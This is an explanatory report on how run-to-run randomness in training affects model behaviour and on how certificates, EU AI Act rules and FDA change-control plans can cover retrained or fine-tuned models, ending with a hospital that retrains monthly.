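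Averaging the models' weights instead gives a single model that is no slower than any of the originals. This works only if there is no loss barrier between the runs, so fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint are good candidates.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged the weights of four fine-tuning runs of a model that ranks search results. The averaged model matched the best of the four on one set of tests and beat all of them on another, although the gains were close to the ordinary variation between runs. This is mild evidence that averaging improves performance. The researchers would have needed to compare several averaged models, each made from a different set of runs, to find out whether averaging makes the result more repeatable.

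Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, reduced the variation within a single run by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints. The test scores of their language model with 13 billion weights rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, and larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones. In one setting, averaging reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.006 to 0.004 and raised its mean from 0.477 to 0.483. The averaged model depends less on the exact step at which training stopped. But all the checkpoints share one seed and one history, so averaging them does not necessarily bring two separate runs closer together.

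Averaging also reduces only the variation that comes from differences between the averaged runs. For example, averaging several post-training runs of one of Chang and colleagues' models would not reduce the variation from the pretraining run, which is larger.

Fixing only some sources of randomness is easier but seems to achieve little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million weights five times in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. With five runs per condition, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

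### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble trained on one dataset may not help when the data change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and materials. For each retraining, they resampled the training data with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. On nine datasets, two such models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8% to 22% of the test molecules.

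Ensembling five networks trained on the same resample did not reliably reduce this churn, and neither did averaging weights within a run. Bagging, which trains each of the five networks on a different resample, reduced churn by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy. Part of this reduction comes from the test's design, because five resamples together contain about 99% of the original examples, so two bagged predictors have learned from nearly the same data. Bagging would probably help less if a developer replaced much of the dataset with new examples.

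Prastalo and Jablonka then added a direct penalty on disagreement. They trained two networks together on different resamples, with the loss

(loss of A on its data) + (loss of B on its data) + λ · (disagreement between A and B).

The last term compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to each possible answer, and λ sets its importance. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' predictions. This reduced churn by a further 45% on the median dataset compared with bagging two networks, which takes about as much computation. On one dataset, churn fell from 16.1% for a single network to 5.7%.

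These networks had two hidden layers and at most 4,658 training examples, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Prastalo and Jablonka also suggest a method that takes less compute, which is to train one extra model and look for predictions that differ between the two. Reviewing the 30% of molecules with the largest differences would have caught 58% to 100% of the changed predictions. A developer could similarly use a second fine-tuning run to choose which prompts to examine by hand.

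If an earlier model is already in use, the developer can also train its replacement partly to imitate the old model's answers. This reduces churn for users, but the new model may inherit the old one's mistakes.

### Changing the training settings

Some changes to the training recipe reduce sensitivity without requiring additional models. Three have done so, though only in small models: Kwok and colleagues' longer warm-up (a more gradual rise in the learning rate at the start), damping in AdamW, which also raised the loss, and Engstrom and colleagues' metasmooth designs.

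Larger batches have two opposing effects on sensitivity. Quadrupling the batch size halves the random part of the gradient, so different data orders push two runs apart less at each step. But Cai and colleagues found that small batches keep pretraining away from the edge of stability, so larger ones may let training amplify each push more. Developers also often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which would cancel some of the benefit.

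To prevent runs from failing outright, a developer can change how the optimiser uses gradients. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) attributes such failures to training examples whose gradients conflict, and proposes adjusting the gradients during fine-tuning. The method is meant to prevent the kind of collapse that Dodge and colleagues saw in the larger BERT, not to reduce the subtler differences between successful runs.

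Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, can still be sensitive to the seed, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. Some of the weights it adds start at random values, so the seed affects more than the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, as did Fraser and colleagues, and both groups' scores varied between seeds. Neither result shows whether training all the weights would have produced more or less variation.

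## What can a certificate for a trained model cover?

A certificate, meaning any formal statement that a system meets stated requirements, can cover a frozen checkpoint (one set of weights that nobody changes afterwards), a training recipe (and so every model that a developer might train with it), or a checkpoint together with certain permitted changes, such as fine-tuning on a customer's data. Each needs different evidence. A test that is adequate for a frozen checkpoint may reveal very little about the recipe that produced it.

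### A frozen checkpoint

Sensitive dependence in training does not make direct tests of frozen weights any less valid. Changing one digit early in training might have produced a different model, but the tests are run on the model in use. Similarly, we can measure the temperature on a given day even though chaos makes it hard to forecast three weeks ahead.

Direct testing also has limits. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.1%. A service that handles ten million similar prompts a day could still produce up to 10,000 harmful answers daily. The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, and attackers look for unusual ones.

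The tester also needs to test the whole system, because the same weights can behave very differently when something else changes, as Nief and colleagues' models did with a different system prompt. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists other changes outside the weights that can alter a system's risks, such as new tools, new data sources and different input or output filters. A certificate for a checkpoint should therefore record these parts of the system along with a hash of the weights. The hash shows any change to the weights, but not whether the change matters. Compressing the weights into a shorter number format, for example, changes the hash even if it hardly changes the answers.

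Developers also test versions that they may change before release. CERRE describes three common ways they do this: entering new models on public comparison sites before commercial release, sending some users of an existing product to an updated version, and giving selected customers private previews. They do this to get feedback, so they may well train the model further afterwards. A rating from a comparison site applies to the checkpoint that took part, so the developer should repeat the most important tests on the final weights.

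The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the evidence comes from one checkpoint, the developer has to repeat the tests after retraining, or use several training runs to show that the results are likely to hold.

Choosing among several runs adds another error. Suppose a developer trains five equally safe models, tests each on its own set of prompts with a standard error of 2.2 points, and releases the one with the best score. On average, that score will be about 2.6 points better than the model's true score. Testing the chosen model again on new prompts gives a score without this bias.

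### A recipe

Certifying a checkpoint requires evidence that one model, trained with a known seed, refuses a large enough share of harmful requests, while certifying a training recipe requires evidence about how that share is distributed across seeds. For example, the evidence might show that at least 95% of runs would produce a model that refuses at least 90% of harmful requests.

How much an auditor can certify depends on the number of runs. Suppose the tested runs refuse 95% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and little measurement error. If the results follow a bell curve, a standard statistical method (a tolerance bound) gives a refusal rate that at least 95% of future runs should exceed, with 95% confidence:

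| Runs tested | Refusal rate that the auditor can certify |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79.7% |
| 5 | 86.6% |
| 10 | 89.2% |
| 20 | 90.2% |
| Unlimited | 91.7% |

With three runs, most of the gap between the average of 95% and the certified 79.7% comes from uncertainty about how much the runs vary. If a few runs fail badly while the rest are alike, a bell curve doesn't fit the results, and the auditor has to count failures instead.

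This calculation is the same whether the spread comes from chaos, underspecified data or ordinary noise. Sensitive dependence matters because it means the developer cannot avoid the calculation by fixing the seed alone. The seed determines which model comes out only if the developer also makes training reproducible across hardware, as Donaghy and colleagues did.

Testing every model before release makes the reliability of the training recipe less important. Suppose 10% of runs produce a bad model, and the release test rejects 90% of the bad models and none of the good ones. Then about 1.1% of released models are bad. Evidence about the recipe is still useful for predicting failures that the release test would probably miss, and for estimating how many runs the developer will discard.

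### A checkpoint with permitted changes

A certificate may not remain valid after even limited fine-tuning, such as training on up to 10,000 documents at a low learning rate, because small changes to training don't always have small effects on behaviour. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with ten harmful examples, and Fraser and colleagues did so with harmless data.

Even if every fine-tuning run on a customer's data produced the same behaviour, that behaviour could differ from the certified model's. Sensitive dependence adds a second problem, because a test of one fine-tuned version may not apply to the next version trained on the same data. The old test results are still useful as a baseline and a guide to which prompts to try first, but they are only indirect evidence about the new version.

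Mathematical guarantees can cover some changes without new tests. But guarantees based on voting or differential privacy limit the effect of changed training examples only up to a certain number, and a customer's dataset usually contains far more. For most models, a certificate can instead cover a procedure that lets the developer make specified changes if each new checkpoint passes specified tests before anyone uses it.

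How far an updated model drifts from the certified one also depends on where each update starts. If a developer fine-tunes each month's model from the previous one, random changes can accumulate. Independent shifts of 2 points a month typically leave the model about 7 points from the certified one after a year. If every update starts from the certified checkpoint, the random part stays at about 2 points, although changes in the data can still move the average.

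### How aviation separates the approvals

Aviation regulators give separate approvals for an aircraft's design, its production and each individual aircraft. *How it Works* (2026), by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the first two. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on the rules the design must meet and how to show that it meets them. The FAA then inspects prototypes, oversees flight tests and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. It audits the factory and its quality system before issuing a production certificate, which approves the manufacturer's ability to build aircraft consistently to that design.

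Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate to fly, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains; a type certificate is not enough. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". The FAA can accept this because it has already examined the factory's ability to make the same product repeatedly.

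Training has rough counterparts to all three. A recipe resembles a design, evidence about the spread between runs resembles a production audit, and tests of a finished checkpoint resemble the approval of one aircraft. The comparison suggests that a developer should have to show that the recipe produces consistent results, not just one good checkpoint, before getting approval for a new run "without further showing".

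According to *Airworthiness*, an aircraft's type design includes drawings and specifications. An inspector can measure a finished part and compare it with the drawing. The comparison with aircraft fails in an important respect, because a neural network's weights have no such drawing. Two good training runs can end with completely different weights. Even if a developer follows the recipe exactly, the resulting model may not be safe, so the inspector has to test its behaviour.

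Manufacturers also design aircraft parts with tolerances, within which small deviations should not matter. Nobody knows how to set a tolerance for a network's starting weights within which its answers would stay the same, since changing the last digit of a single weight can alter many of them.

Models are much easier to copy than aircraft. A developer can copy a checkpoint exactly and check each copy with a hash, so one thorough test can serve millions of users, but any defect the test misses will be in every copy.

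### Retraining under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company legally responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. If someone else makes the modification, they become the provider.

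CERRE gives the legal definition of a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider can therefore reduce later work by describing future updates broadly in the initial assessment.

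The definition is less clear about routine retraining. In one example, which CERRE treats as borderline, a company retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE's examples of changes to the model itself include fine-tuning on different data and training on new human feedback, but not a repeat run on unchanged data. The definition doesn't mention seeds or repeat runs either. But if a new run changes the model's behaviour enough to affect compliance, its legal status should not depend on whether the data also changed.

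EU product guidance also allows a provider to skip tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. An engineer who replaces a printer's power supply can often explain why the paper feed will work as before. It is much harder to identify what fine-tuning has left unchanged. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service examples may have no reason to expect a change in its refusals, but would need at least a short test to rule one out.

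CERRE recommends that regulators exempt most routine updates from the rules on substantial modification, because frequent reassessment could discourage improvements. It also suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial one. These checks would catch gradual drift but not a single routine run that turns out badly, so each update would still need testing.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

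#### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies one of these models becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company then has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold.

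The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a minimum of one third of 10²³ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights would reach this minimum only after about 800 billion tokens. A hospital that trained on a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would use about one eight-hundredth of that number of tokens. Qi and colleagues' ten examples were many orders of magnitude smaller still.

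The threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write documentation, but it would be very poor for deciding whether old safety tests still apply. Falling below it does not exempt a company from the high-risk rules. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights.

*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Commission treats any further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two checkpoints that behave noticeably differently can therefore legally be the same model, so it is important for test reports to identify the exact checkpoint.

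The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed procedure for approving a system together with later changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a new device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain, and the FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

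- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may need a new application and can face legal action.

In the 2024 text, the FDA asks manufacturers to specify what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a change in the patients. They also have to set acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not introduce the change.

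One of the FDA's examples is an alarm system for intensive care. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original. If a retrained version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it. If that version can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan did not include tests of it.

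In its detailed questions about retraining and performance, the FDA does not ask manufacturers for seeds or repeat training runs. It asks how they will account for disagreement between doctors who label the test cases, but not for disagreement between models trained on the same data. The plan reduces this gap by requiring tests of every version before release. Sensitive dependence could make the next version worse, but the tests should reveal this if they cover the affected behaviour.

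Repeat runs would still help at the planning stage by showing how often updates are likely to fail. They would also help prevent a manufacturer from retraining with new seeds until one version passes by luck. If a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing a test, and errors in successive tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such models passes is about 40%. The FDA asks how manufacturers will prevent bias if they reuse test data. Requiring them to report every training attempt would address repeated retraining more directly.

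### Is it affordable to test every fine-tuned model?

A single base model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, many of them made by small companies. Repeating full certification for each version would cost more than many are worth, and companies might respond by updating their models less often, even when an update would fix a known fault. These are good reasons not to require full certification after every change, but weaker reasons to skip testing altogether, since there are cheaper ways to find the versions that need more attention.

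A regulator could require new tests only after large changes, but the size of a change is hard to measure usefully. Measured by compute or number of examples, fine-tuning on Qi and colleagues' ten examples would count as a small change despite its effect on the model. Kwok and colleagues' experiments with BERT showed that the distance between the old and new weights is not reliable either. A regulator can sensibly require a full test for changes above a certain size, but should still require a short test for smaller ones.

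A short regression suite, a fixed set of prompts for checking that old behaviour has survived, measures the change in behaviour directly. If an update makes a model comply with 2% of the harmful requests it used to refuse, a suite of 150 such requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that the model now complies with. For a change that affects 0.2% of requests, the suite would need about 1,500 to have the same chance. Some answers also change by chance, so the tester should sample several answers per prompt and rerun the old model for comparison. If the new model differs from the old one by more than this noise, it goes on to the full test.

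Chang and colleagues' results can help testers choose the prompts. Models from the same pretraining run tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so attacks that nearly succeeded on the certified checkpoint are good candidates for testing its fine-tuned versions. After a new pretraining run, testers should search for attacks again. Fine-tuning on very different data could also create new weaknesses, so the suite should include some new prompts. Keeping some prompts secret would stop developers from training on them.

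Computing time is unlikely to be the main cost of such a suite. Testing ten thousand fine-tuned versions with 150 prompts each requires 1.5 million answers, which a service that handles ten million prompts a day could produce in less than four hours. Human review costs far more, particularly if only a doctor or another specialist can judge the answers.

Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a test with 3,000 prompts will probably miss the problem, but a service that gives ten million answers a day will produce about 100 examples a day. A hospital that generates 200 answers a day would wait 500 days on average for the first. Someone also has to recognise the failure, and a user who asked for harmful help has no reason to report getting it. Monitoring is a useful addition to tests before release,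 but a poor substitute for them when a single failure could cause serious harm.

### A hospital that retrains every month

Suppose a hospital buys a certified language model that reads nurses' notes and flags patients who need urgent attention. The hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes and retrains it every month on the latest twelve months of data. The certificate covers the vendor's checkpoint. Unless it also covers a procedure for local retraining, it doesn't apply to any of the versions the hospital trains.

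In the United States, the vendor could include the monthly updates in its change plan. The FDA accepts plans for changes at individual sites if the plans explain which local conditions justify the changes. In one of its examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and updates it only at the relevant sites. The hospital would have to follow the authorised method. If its doctors used a different standard to decide which test cases were urgent, the update would fall outside the plan and would probably require a new application.

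In the EU, a monthly update is probably not a substantial modification if the vendor planned for retraining in its initial assessment and the update stays within the limits set there. If the vendor did not plan for retraining and set limits in that assessment, and the update affects compliance, the hospital could become the provider and need a new conformity assessment. The same could happen if the hospital began to use the flags for a new purpose, such as deciding which patients to send home. These rules will apply from August 2028 if the system falls under EU product safety law as a medical device that requires an outside assessment.

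Whatever the law requires, the hospital needs a test that can distinguish a worse model from one that scored badly by chance. In a hypothetical example, the certified model finds 95% of urgent cases, and the hospital will accept a drop of at most 3 percentage points. It keeps 400 urgent cases out of the training data and runs the certified model and the new one on them. If the models disagree on 4% of these cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1 point. To be 95% confident that the true drop is below 3 points, the hospital can accept a new model only if it misses at most five more of the 400 cases than the certified model does.

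Before the first update, the hospital could train perhaps ten models on the January data with different seeds. Suppose their true sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1 point and is no worse on average than the certified model's. Together with the measurement error, this would make about one monthly update in six fail the test. The hospital can then expect about two rejected updates a year and plan to keep the previous model in service during those months. It should also test for false alarms, since a model that flags every patient would find all the urgent cases.

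If an update fails, the hospital can legitimately retrain with another seed, because another run may be better. But each retry also raises the chance that a weak model will pass by luck, so the hospital should record every attempt and use new test cases.

Comparing each new version with the original model is as important as comparing it with last month's. If the hospital compared it only with last month's, each version could miss five more cases than the one before and still pass. After a year, the model could miss 60 more of the 400 urgent cases than the certified version, a loss of 15 percentage points. Testing against both versions, as the FDA recommends, prevents this. Starting each month's fine-tuning from the certified checkpoint would also reduce the drift, though the data would still change from month to month.

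The medical test would not reveal every side effect of fine-tuning. Nurses' notes contain few examples of requests that the model should refuse, so the hospital also needs a short set of tests on topics such as dangerous drug advice and patient privacy. It should run these tests with the system prompt and software that staff will use. It also has to add cases to the medical test as new treatments and types of patient appear. Otherwise, the model could keep passing while becoming less useful on the wards.

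Other systems in the hospital may depend on the model's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses its scores to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses them to set the alarm threshold after the operation. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. But the scores now have a different distribution, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital has to test the connected systems together. It also needs a way to restore the previous version of the model quickly if missed emergencies increase after an update.
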